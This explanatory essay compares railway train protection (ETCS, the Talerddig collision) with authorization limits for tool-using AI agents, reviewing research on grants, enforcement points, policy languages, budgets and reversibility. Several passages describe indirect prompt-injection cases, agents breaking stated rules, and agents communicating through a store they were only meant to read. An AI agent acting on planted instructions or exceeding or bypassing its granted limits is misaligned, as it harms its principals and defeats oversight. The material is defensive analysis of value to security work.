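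To stop in that distance, the train had to slow at about 0.5 metres per second squared, well below the 0.7 in the worked example. It slowed at only about 0.27 because its wheels were sliding. It passed the marker at 54 km/h, left the loop and slid down the steep single line beyond, where it hit the eastbound train 1,080 metres past the marker. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries.

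ETCS intervened in the right order and could do nothing more. Its last step, the emergency brake, added no braking force because on this type of train it is no stronger than the full service brake. Sand on the rails would have improved the grip, but the automatic sander did not work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use the manual one. Maintenance staff had checked the automatic sander two nights earlier by pressing a test button, and sand came out. RAIB found that the button could produce sand even when the circuit had faults that would stop the sander working in service.

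RAIB identified a possible underlying cause in the calculation. The signalling's designers had assumed that trains would brake at a predictable rate whatever the state of the rails. They had also accepted smaller safety margins because ETCS supervises trains continuously. These choices made the sanders more important, and RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised this. No physical protection stopped a train that overran the loop from entering the single line.

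ERA's reliability target for the ETCS equipment on a train is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. ERA warns against assuming that this target covers how well the brakes work. It covers only the equipment's failure to command them, and ERA notes that braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model.

An authority to use a stretch of track is safe only while every other train stays within its own. The eastbound train never exceeded its authority, and the collision happened about 360 metres before the point where that authority ended. After the westbound driver reported the slide by radio, the signaller told the eastbound driver to continue to that point and stop. RAIB concluded that stopping the eastbound train at once would have made the collision less severe but would not have prevented it.

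### Taking back an authority

A signaller may need to cancel a route after a train has received authority to use it. The example train, travelling at 160 km/h, takes about 66 seconds to stop, including the delay. If the signaller could move the points or give the track to another train during that time, cancelling the route would create the danger it was meant to avoid.

Interlockings prevent this with approach locking. Withdrawing the permission turns the signal red at once, but the route stays locked. According to *Quick Release of Approach Locking*, a railway design paper from Transport for New South Wales, the locking must last until the train has had enough time to stop or the equipment has proved that the train is no longer approaching. Under RSSB's *Approach Locking*, a British standard, the route can also be released once a train that couldn't stop in time has passed the signal and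 reached the track circuits beyond, which detect the train and lock the points themselves. Indian Railways keeps a cancelled route locked for a predetermined time and counts every cancellation.

ETCS can withdraw an authority more quickly because the train can report whether it can stop. The radio block centre proposes a new, closer end point, and the computer on the train checks it against the braking curve. The computer accepts the new end point if the train can stop there; otherwise it rejects the request, the train keeps its old end point, and the track ahead stays reserved for it. ERA calls this a co-operative revocation.

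In an emergency, the signaller can't wait for agreement before shortening a train's movement authority (MA). *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* (2026), a draft procedure from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, covers dangers the control system can't detect, such as one a driver reports by phone. The signaller picks a new stopping place anywhere between the train and the danger. If that place is too close to the train, the emergency brake may come on, and the train trips if it runs past. The draft also calls for as few commands as possible, to reduce mistakes.

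A companion draft, Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), lets the signaller stop or slow every train in an area with a single action. It avoids triggering the trains' emergency brakes, because emergency stops take longer to recover from, can damage heavy freight trains and may leave trains in unsuitable places. A train too close to the area to slow down before entering it slows down inside.

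Safety reviewers of this second draft objected that drawing the area on a screen takes time the signaller may not have, and suggested preparing areas in advance. They also asked who would check that each train had stopped if radio interference blocked a message. Trains running without a movement authority are another problem because the signaller has to contact their drivers one by one.

### Restricted modes

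ETCS can give full protection only when it has a valid authority and complete data about the train and the track. When any of this is missing, the train can often still move, but in a mode that gives the driver more responsibility and usually limits the train to a lower speed. The main modes, based on ERA's definitions, are as follows.

| Mode | When it applies | What the equipment enforces | What the driver must do |
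|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | The train has an authority and complete data | Speed and distance | Drive within the limits shown |
| Limited supervision | Some of the track data is missing | Partial protection against speeding and overrunning | Obey lineside signals and operating rules |
| On sight | The train has an authority, but another train may be on the track ahead | At least a speed ceiling | Stay slow enough to stop short of any obstacle |
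| Staff responsible | The train has no authority | A speed limit | Take full responsibility for the movement |
| Shunting | Staff are moving vehicles without train data | A speed limit | Follow the shunting signals or instructions |
| Unfitted | The line has no working ETCS equipment | A speed ceiling | Rely on signals and rules outside ETCS |

In on-sight mode, for example, the computer still calculates braking curves for the known end point but does not account for vehicles standing on the track. Only the driver can see those, so the railway keeps the speed low enough for the driver to stop in time.

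These mode changes can happen while the train is moving. If a change gives the driver more responsibility, the driver must acknowledge it, or the computer applies the brakes. A train driver can lose protection this way, like a pilot who drops to a simpler autopilot mode, but the driver is told about the change, and the lower speed gives the driver more time to compensate for the lost protection.

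### From drivers to unattended trains

Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4:

- **Grade 0:** A driver runs the train by sight, with no automatic protection.
- **Grade 1:** A driver runs the train, and a protection system enforces the limits.
- **Grade 2:** The train drives itself between stations, with a driver in the cab to start it and take over if necessary. Thameslink trains run this way under ETCS through central London.
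- **Grade 3:** Nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can deal with the doors and emergencies, as on London's Docklands Light Railway.
- **Grade 4:** The train runs with no staff on board, as on the Copenhagen Metro.

ETCS has an automatic driving mode in which a separate system works the motors and brakes in place of the driver. ERA requires ETCS to keep protecting fully against speeding and overrunning in this mode. The automatic driver follows a timetable and can make its own choices about speed. A train therefore has more autonomy at grade 2 than at grade 1, but its movement authority still ends where it would if a human were driving.

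At the higher grades, a railway also has to replace the driver's other work. At Talerddig, the westbound driver reported the slide to the signaller, alerted the guard and warned passengers before the impact. Afterwards, a guard called the emergency services, and staff gave first aid. An unattended railway needs other ways to do all of this. It also needs ways to keep people and objects off the track, which is easier on an enclosed metro than on a rural line across Wales.

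### Four properties of a movement authority

A movement authority ends at a definite point, so the driver and the computer can both check the train's position against it without judging whether going a little further would be reasonable. The end point also limits the combined effect of the driver's actions, because the train may not pass it however many times the driver speeds up and slows down. The original MCAS had no limit on the combined effect of its repeated commands.

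The enforcing system acts independently of the driver, so the limit does not rely on the driver's attention or good intentions. The limit still depends on whatever the driver and the system share. At Talerddig, they shared the brakes, the sanders and the rails, all of which were inadequate for both at the same time.

The margin depends on how well the train can stop. An excellent driver of a heavy freight train has to start braking as early as a novice would, because skill doesn't shorten the braking distance once the emergency brake is on. For an AI agent, the comparable quantity would be the number of actions it completes before it halts.

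Finally, the train needs renewed permission to keep going. If the signaller is distracted or the radio fails, the train must stop no later than the end of its last authority. With open-ended permission, it would carry on until somebody got a message through. Requiring renewal does mean that some failures delay trains that were in no danger. A person doesn't have to approve each extension, though. On a busy line, the equipment extends authorities all day along routes the signaller has set, because it can establish that the next section of track is clear.

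## Writing down what a software agent may do

A train's movement authority can be short because the track fixes its route. An AI agent with access to a code repository, a mailbox and a company card has far more choices, so its principal has to state more limits.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that people usually state only a goal, such as "triage these tickets", and leave the model to infer the operations. They recommend granting authority through an explicit record that software can check before each tool call.

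### The parts of a grant

Suppose Nina, a developer on a billing team, wants an agent to "clean up old branches". The table lists each part of a complete grant for the job and what could go wrong if she left that part out. A sub-agent is an agent that the first agent starts and gives part of the work.

| Part | What Nina's grant says | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent acts for Nina, using its own account | The server's log shows a deletion but not who wanted it |
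| Purpose | Remove branches that nobody needs any more | The agent has nothing to go on when a branch passes every test but is clearly still in use |
| Resources | The billing repository: Nina's local branches, and server branches whose names begin with "nina/" | The agent deletes a colleague's branches |
| Operations and arguments | List any branch. Delete one named branch per command, if the main branch contains all its work and nobody has changed it for 90 days. No patterns or forced deletions | A pattern matches more branches than Nina expected |
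| Recipients of data | Branch names and authors go only to Nina | The agent pastes the list, including the names of unreleased products, into an outside service |
| Spending and count limits | At most 40 deletions, including any by sub-agents. Every release branch and every branch under review must still exist afterwards | A mistake in the age test empties the repository one branch at a time |
| Expiry | 18:00 today, or when the job is finished, if that is sooner | The agent deletes more branches next month, when Nina has forgotten about it |
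| Sub-agents | One sub-agent may list and sort branches. It may not delete any or start other agents | A sub-agent with a sorting job receives the right to delete |
| Return to a person | Ask Nina before deleting anything if more than 40 branches qualify, if a branch's status is unclear, or if an earlier deletion may or may not have worked | The agent guesses, and Nina finds out from the log |

Nina has replaced "old" with conditions that a program can test. Git, the software most programmers use to track versions of their code, can show whether the main branch contains another branch's work. It doesn't record who created a branch, so the grant relies on the team's habit of starting branch names with the developer's name. The conditions are stricter than Nina's request, so an abandoned experiment that nobody merged will remain, and she will have to deal with it herself.

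Numerical limits can't replace a statement of the user's purpose. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday for no more than $1,500. The agent finds a fare of $847. If it booked a $1,400 seat instead, the payment would be within the limit but would violate the instruction to book the cheapest flight.

A grant names a principal because somebody has to answer for what the agent does. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that an organisation can question or sanction a colleague who signs something off. When an agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility.

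Recipients need their own entry because permission to read a document does not include permission to send it anywhere. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that must write a report from approved records. It could process them on the company's own machines or send a larger set to an outside analysis service. Both plans might produce an adequate report, but the second discloses far more. They conclude that limiting an agent to the access its plan requires is not enough, because the agent may have chosen a plan that requires too much.

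The grant expires when the task ends as well as at a set time, because a credential can remain valid after the task is over. Surapani and colleagues note that the same call may be right as the first step of a task but wrong as the fiftieth.

The conditions for returning to Nina determine how the agent handles cases the other parts don't settle. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone inside its limits, ask at the boundary, and, outside them, either refer the matter upwards or do nothing. In *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo looked for such stopping points and other controls in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described how software handles the agent's tool calls, but only six made clear where a person could intervene. The sample was not representative, and developers may have controls they don't publish.

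### Where software can enforce the limits

Nina can put a limit in the prompt, in the software around the model, in the agent's credential or in the service that receives the call.

| Place | What it can take into account | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything Nina can put in words | The model misreads or disregards it |
| Software around the model | The proposed call, its arguments and the steps before it | The agent reaches the service by another route |
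| Credential | The account, the kind of operation and the expiry time | It is too coarse to include the purpose or the recipient |
| Receiving service | The exact record, amount or recipient at that moment | The service has little information about the task |

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check at the receiving service is hard to bypass but usually lacks context about the task. Moving the check closer to the model lets it take more account of the task but makes it easier to bypass.

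The prompt is the weakest place for a limit because the model can read the instruction and still propose a call that breaks it, and nothing in the prompt can stop that call. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such an instruction a "Pretty Please" request and recommends a hard limit wherever someone can define the policy precisely enough.

Experiments differ on how much such requests help. In *MetaAct* (2026), agents broke rules about equally often whether or not the prompt stated them, about 40% of the time in a simulated online shop and 70% in simulated science tasks. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), putting the policy in Claude Sonnet 5's prompt reduced the share of threatening scenarios in which it made forbidden calls from over 98% to about 14%. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that violations fell less, from 95% of risky cases to 41%, when the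 prompt contained general rules but the agent lacked facts it needed to apply them.

Instructions are therefore worth giving, but a principal can't know in advance how well they will work. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove this uncertainty. In *AgentPolicyForge*, separate models that checked the same calls let forbidden ones through in 10% to 17% of threatening scenarios.

A fixed rule outside the model gives the same result every time, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks help only where the system's recorded state shows whether a call breaks the policy. For example, a program can check whether the main branch contains a branch's work, but not whether a colleague has lost interest in an experiment. Where fixed checks apply, they can also help an agent finish its task, because a forbidden change may otherwise corrupt the data without producing an error.

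A limit can also disappear on its way from the grant to the service. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records the summary and the recipient correctly, then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service would accept this credential for any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets:

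*effects the controls allow* ⊆ *effects the grant allows*

The controls may block some things the grant allows, at the cost of useful work, but they must not allow anything outside it.

Nina's grant would have to be written in all four places. The server can refuse to delete release branches, whoever makes the request. The credential can cover one repository and expire at 18:00. The software around the model can check each branch's name and age, and the number of deletions. The purpose has to go in the prompt, because only the model can apply it.

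### The confused deputy

Surapani and colleagues trace how an agent handling invoices could become a confused deputy, using its rights for the wrong party:

1. A user asks the agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text asking for a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read.
4. The sub-agent calls the payment service with a valid credential.
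5. The service confirms the credential and pays.

The payment service identified its caller correctly but could not detect that a stranger's text, rather than the user, had prompted the payment. Planting such text in material an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's text in the same stream, and can act on either with the user's rights.

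Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, or filter the instructions out. Both reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. Surapani and colleagues therefore focus on what the agent could do if it obeyed. In another of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The grant covers only reading that week's calendar, so the software refuses both the salary lookup and the email without having to recognise the invitation as an attack.

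The same protection works when nobody is attacking. In Biometric Update's example of Emily and the dashboard, Vuppala proposes letting the assistant submit only one request, for viewing access to one dashboard. A separate service holds the credential that can change access, and it takes the account and the dashboard from the approved request, not from the assistant. If Emily says the owner is away and asks the assistant to grant access directly, the application rejects the call because it comes from the assistant.

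A stricter design, the object-capability approach, gives the agent no broad rights that it could misuse. A program can act on something only if it has received a reference to it, and the reference carries the right to use it. An agent that holds references to 12 invoices but none to a payment account can't pay anyone. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach from the person through to the tool.

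Surapani and colleagues distinguish three ways for authority to reach a service. The agent can carry it, which is simple but leaves the most room for a confused deputy. The owner can confirm the action when it comes up, which takes the owner's time. Or the receiving service can check both the agent and the user, which requires the service and the agent's software to share a format for this information. They would let agents carry authority for low-risk reading, have the service check medium-risk operations, and ask the owner about payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

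They also rated how well three arrangements meet seven requirements. The first connects an agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, and OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a person's account on another service. The second is Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform. The third is an example workflow in which an agent at one company delegates to an agent at another.

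| Requirement | Model Context Protocol with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to those responsible | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State the delegation explicitly | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrow the authority at each handover | None | None | None |
| Limit the combined use of information | None | None | None |
| End the authority in time | Substantial | Substantial | None |
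| Check each call before it runs | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep records that resist tampering | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings come from documentation, so they show what each arrangement provides for rather than how it performs in use. The main gaps arise because a call carries a credential but no description of the task. On Bedrock, for instance, the service can identify the agent's role but not the person the agent is working for. A second agent works under the role's permissions, even if the user delegated much less.

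### Languages for writing the rules

A policy language lets a person or a model write limits in a form that software can check. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one whose rules have a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The proposed transfer triggers the rule, and the software checks whether Bob is a family member. If he is not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute another action or have the model re-examine its plan.

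AgentSpec rules prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less dependable. In tests with simulated household robots, they caught only 71% of hazards, although 96% of their warnings were correct.

An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and condition apply, so a dangerous call that nobody foresaw goes ahead. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks any tool call that no rule allows. This is safer, but the rules then have to cover everything the agent legitimately needs, and those needs may become clear only during the task.

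Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's chat account, so a model proposes a wider policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the change needs approval. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect automatically.

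An instruction in one of the recent messages might lead the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger. The solver would still class the change as an expansion, and the approver could refuse it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because its policy updates depended on a model filtering out malicious instructions. The solver deals with this weakness only if the approver is careful, because the to-do list and the attack both produce requests for more access and the approver has to tell them apart.

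Progent's rules apply to each call separately. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Google, shows why such rules can permit too much. Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A rule that allows the payment tool would let the agent pay anyone any amount, and nobody can add the correct name and amount to the rule until the agent has looked them up. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount in last week's list.

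A model writes the Sapien policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else, so planted text can't influence what the policy permits. Tiffany and colleagues tested the policy by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. The policy still blocked 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without restrictions. These results are not directly comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which comes from attacks on running agents, because some of those agents may have resisted by themselves.

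No policy language can supply a limit that the principal never expressed. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a wide policy, which may permit harmful calls. If the principal asks only to "clean up old branches", Sapien could reasonably allow the agent to delete old remote branches.

### Limits on the combined effect

As with the original MCAS, small permitted actions can add up. A $50 limit on each payment still allows an agent to spend $5,000 in 100 payments. A separate limit on total spending of, say, $200 applies however many payments the agent makes.

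*RATION* (2026) instructs a model to look for three kinds of limit in a user's request: permitted values, a maximum for each call, and a total across calls. A total also needs a time period, because a total that applies only to one session resets whenever the agent opens a new one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, therefore sets budgets per agent as well as per session, and limits how many changes an agent can make in a given time.

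A limit on a total can apply to information too. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that counts how much data an agent has obtained from a database during a task. In a pilot with 36 runs on a small table of expenses, the agents counted the rows and then tried to list them all, with or without the gateway. When the gateway refused, they took one extra step and still answered correctly, without receiving the rows they didn't need.

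#### Limits on the resulting state

Counting actions doesn't show whether they were harmful. Deleting the branch behind next week's release could be serious, even though forty other deletions may do no damage. So Nina's grant, like a movement authority, also limits the end result by specifying which branches must still exist.

A limit on the state an agent's actions produce applies whichever tools the agent uses and in whatever order. But the software has to predict that state before it allows a tool call, and other people may be changing it at the same time. For example, a company might forbid its agent to take an account below $10,000. While the agent's payment is waiting, two employees' payments could bring the balance so close to $10,000 that the agent's payment would break the limit.

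#### Rules about sequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes violations visible in a single call, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from those that can be recognized only from earlier events, such as an email to an outsider after the agent has read customer records.

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that records what an agent has done in a session and blocks any call that would complete a prohibited combination of actions. Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result would not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the kind of task.

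Muruaga's guarantee holds only if somebody has listed every prohibited combination and the system decides on calls one at a time. Providing it also reduced agents' success at their tasks by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. Rules about kinds of action are imprecise, so an agent that has read a confidential file may be unable to send an email about something else. Zhou and Zhang survey more precise systems that track where each piece of data came from and block a message only if it depends on restricted data. These systems need accurate labels that stay attached when the agent summarises or combines its sources.

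#### Totals shared between agents

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves with an example that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Two agents share a budget of 10, and neither has spent anything. Each finds that it can spend 6, so together they spend 12. One remedy is a central ledger that checks the total before each purchase. The other is to give each agent a fixed share, but then one agent can't use what another has left over.

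Several existing formats don't solve this problem. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents and passing authority between them, lets a credential state that a sub-agent may spend up to 50 cents. This is a ceiling written on one credential, and the protocol leaves the running total to other software. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. If an agent with a budget *B* has spent *s* and passes budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₖ to sub-agents working at the same time, then:

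*b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B* − *s*

It also requires that a sub-agent's permissions be no wider than its parent's and expire no later. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that deducts each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 could give a sub-agent −5 and end up with 15. The developers have fixed this, but it shows that the code that tracks allowances needs as much care as the limits themselves.

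A central ledger also has to handle simultaneous and failed requests. Zhou and Zhang consider an agent that may buy one item and uses two sub-agents to look for it. Before either sub-agent buys, it must reserve the item in the ledger, and the ledger must check and record the reservation in a single step so that the two can't both reserve it. If a purchase then times out, the shop may still have completed it, so the ledger should keep the item reserved until somebody finds out.

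If an order times out, an agent can retry it with the same identification number, so that the shop recognises the retry and doesn't sell the item twice. But the agent may instead order the item from another shop, where the number won't prevent a duplicate purchase.

An agent's spending is easier to limit than its use of information because amounts of money can be added up. Surapani and colleagues note that a person's calendar, location and contacts may together reveal a relationship that none of them shows alone. They found nothing in their sources that limits such combinations according to the task. A gateway like FactGate's can count what an agent has read, but the count doesn't measure what the agent can infer.

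### Does the comparison with aircraft and trains hold?

Engineers can set limits on a train or an autopilot in advance because they know a good deal about how it works. The comparison with software depends on four premises.

**Someone can list the possible actions in advance.** A payment interface can meet this premise if its only operation is to pay an amount to an approved payee. An open command line doesn't meet it, because its user can run any installed program, combine several programs or write a new one. An agent that can't use the delete command may still be able to write a script that deletes the same files. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single command in a command line can do the work of many clicks and carry wider authority over files, networks and other programs.

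**The effects of each action are known.** When the payment interface pays an approved supplier $200, the direct effect is clear. An agent with broader access often works from incomplete or outdated information. According to Chen and colleagues, a tool's state may become visible only after a call to it has succeeded. Tools can also change. Zhou and Zhang give the example of one that starts forwarding data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. Railways don't fully meet this premise either. At Talerddig, the signalling's designers had assumed more grip than the rails provided.

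**Enforcement is independent of the operator.** A bank can enforce a payment limit on its own computers, which the customer's agent can't alter. A programming agent that runs under its user's account may be able to edit the file containing its restrictions, or run a program that bypasses the checks. *The Law of Stop* (2026) mentions an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. This premise is the easiest of the four to satisfy, because the owner can usually move the limit to a system the agent doesn't control.

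A train can generally stop safely, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so aviation relies on pilots who can take over. Whether a software agent can stop safely depends on what it is doing. Between two payments, it can stop and leave every account in order. It may not be able to stop safely while moving a million customer records to a new database. If it halts after 600,000, the company's website may look for customers in the wrong place, and new orders may go into the database that the company is about to retire.

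The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* argues that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on what was stopped. Shutting off the model, for example, leaves the surrounding program running, along with any calls it has already issued. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of that surrounding software, reports that killing a run at one point in its start-up leaves its command running and leaves behind a lock, a marker that can keep other programs from using the same data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

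### Redesigning the interfaces

Someone who favours the comparison can reply that railways created these conditions by building tracks, signals and interlockings, and that software teams could do the same. Nina's team could replace the command line with a tool that deletes one named branch and refuses if the branch has unmerged work. The engineers moving customer records could work in batches of 1,000, each of which either succeeds completely or changes nothing. If the website could read from both databases during the move, the agent could stop safely after any batch.

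The reply is right that much of the difficulty comes from the interface, not the agent. But somebody has to build and maintain a narrow tool for every job, and companies use agents partly to avoid specifying each job. An agent that can only delete merged branches can't investigate why the server rejected a deletion, or adapt to a repository that uses different names. Tiffany and colleagues measured small losses from restricting agents, and Muruaga measured larger ones, but both used fixed sets of tasks. Their results don't show how much work a company would lose by taking away the command line.

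Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing this burden by granting authority in stages. The agent first gets permission to look around, then either proposes a plan within its existing limits or asks for a specific extension. Nina could have the agent list the branches before she decides on the 90 days and the maximum of 40. This would require her attention twice, but she could see the branches before setting the limits.

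A team can also set stricter limits on actions that could do more damage. The rules in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* let agents read everywhere and make ordinary changes in a development system without approval. Changes to the system that customers use require approval. Deletions require approval in the development system and are forbidden in the customers' system.

Redesign is most worthwhile for repetitive work that can do serious harm, such as making payments or changing people's access. It suits exploratory programming less well, because nobody knows in advance which commands will be useful. For that work, the team can give the agent an unrestricted command line inside an isolated copy of the repository, and make a narrow, checked interface the only way for changes to leave it.

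## Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

A principal can't foresee every mistake when granting authority, and an overseer can't check every call. But some mistakes matter less because someone can undo them, so a principal may be willing to leave actions that risk only those mistakes to the agent. This works only if someone can tell, before a call runs, whether its effects can be undone.

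An action is reversible if someone already entitled to do so can fully restore the prior state before outsiders have seen or relied on the change. It is compensable if nobody can undo it exactly but a further action can make up for its effects at a bounded cost. It is irreversible if nobody can undo or make up for its effects at an acceptable cost. An action's recovery window is the time during which someone can still undo it or make up for its effects.

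### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, formalize these definitions. They consider a user who changes a request while the agent is working. In one example, the agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. The agent can easily drop its own notes and reasoning, but whether it can take back an action in the world depends on that action's class.

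In the table, exec(*a*) is the effect of action *a* on the world, *a*⁻¹ is an inverse action, and id means the world stays as it was. The symbol ∘ joins two actions, and the one on the right happens first.

| Class | Condition | Examples | Cost if the user changes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | exec(*a*) ≡ id | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id | Creating a file, setting a flag | Running the inverse, which is usually cheap |
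| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leaves the world acceptable under the new request | Sending an email and then a correction; booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee | The cost of the compensation |
| Irreversible | No compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Settling a payment; deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, but their formal condition, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also meets that condition, because a second deletion changes nothing more. The reference documentation of the Model Context Protocol uses "idempotent" in this usual sense. The table uses a stricter condition that matches Zhai and colleagues' verbal description.

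Irreversible actions by definition can't be undone, so even a more capable model can't unsend an email. According to Zhai and colleagues, only a change to the tools or the workflow can reduce the consequences, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving the irreversible steps until last.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

*ρ*(*T*) = (number of available tools that change nothing or are reversible) / (number of available tools)

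Suppose an event-planning agent has two search tools, three drafting tools, five tools for messages and bookings, and two for payments. Its ratio is 5/12, or about 0.42.

The ratio is easy to work out before a task starts, but it counts tools rather than calls. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* calls will contain, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* calls with unavoidable costs. For the event planner, that would be 58 calls in 100. But if the agent makes 95 searches and five bookings, only the five bookings have unavoidable costs. The inference holds only if the riskier tools make up at least as large a share of the calls as they do of the tool list.

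Zhai and colleagues also tested agents on simulated tasks with different ratios. An agent that undid the conflicting work and replanned scored 3.70 out of 5 for the quality of its result at a ratio of 1.0, and 2.92 at 0.25. The score of an agent that knew about the change from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so the difficulty of undoing work explains only part of the decline.

### Roots in planning and machine learning

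Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for sequences of actions, studied reversibility before language-model agents existed. They wanted to keep a planner out of dead ends from which it could no longer reach its goal. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* is uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if one fixed sequence of actions *π* undoes it from every state in *S* where it can run:

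*π*[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

Here *a*[*s*] is the state that results from applying *a* in state *s*. The set *S* is part of the definition, so an action may be reversible in some circumstances and not in others.

Suppose an agent gives an employee, Ben, access to a dashboard, using a tool that works whether or not he already has access. Revoking the access later restores the original state only if Ben had no access before. He ends up with access in either case, so nobody can tell which state to restore unless someone recorded whether he had access before. A tool that refused to grant access Ben already had would avoid the problem, because a successful grant would mean he had none.

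It can be hard to work out whether an action is reversible even with a complete formal description of every action, which people who use software agents rarely have. Faber and colleagues note that deciding whether a reverse plan of moderate length works from every state is NP-complete, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, researchers have tried to estimate how reversible an action is. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots in two skills at once, doing a task and returning to the start. Before each action, the software estimated how well the robot could return afterwards. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the software blocked the action and sent the robot back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets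 by 78% without lengthening the task.

As the robot learned, it could return from more states, so reversibility in this sense depends on the agent's skill as well as on the world. The estimates were least reliable early in training, when the robot still got stuck and needed a manual reset. A company would not want an agent to learn by this kind of trial and error which company records can be recovered.

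*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that the effect of penalising an agent for irreversible changes depends on which state the designers use for comparison. In one simulation, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had not taken its last action. If other people have made changes since an agent acted, someone undoing its work must likewise choose between restoring the starting state and recreating what would have existed without the agent's action.

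### The scale from R0 to R4

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turn these ideas into a scale for AI agents' tool calls. For each class, they suggest a default for what the agent may do by itself.

| Class | Name | Test | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The principal can restore the exact prior state | Act, then notify |
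| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

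An action is exactly restorable, and so belongs in R1, only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

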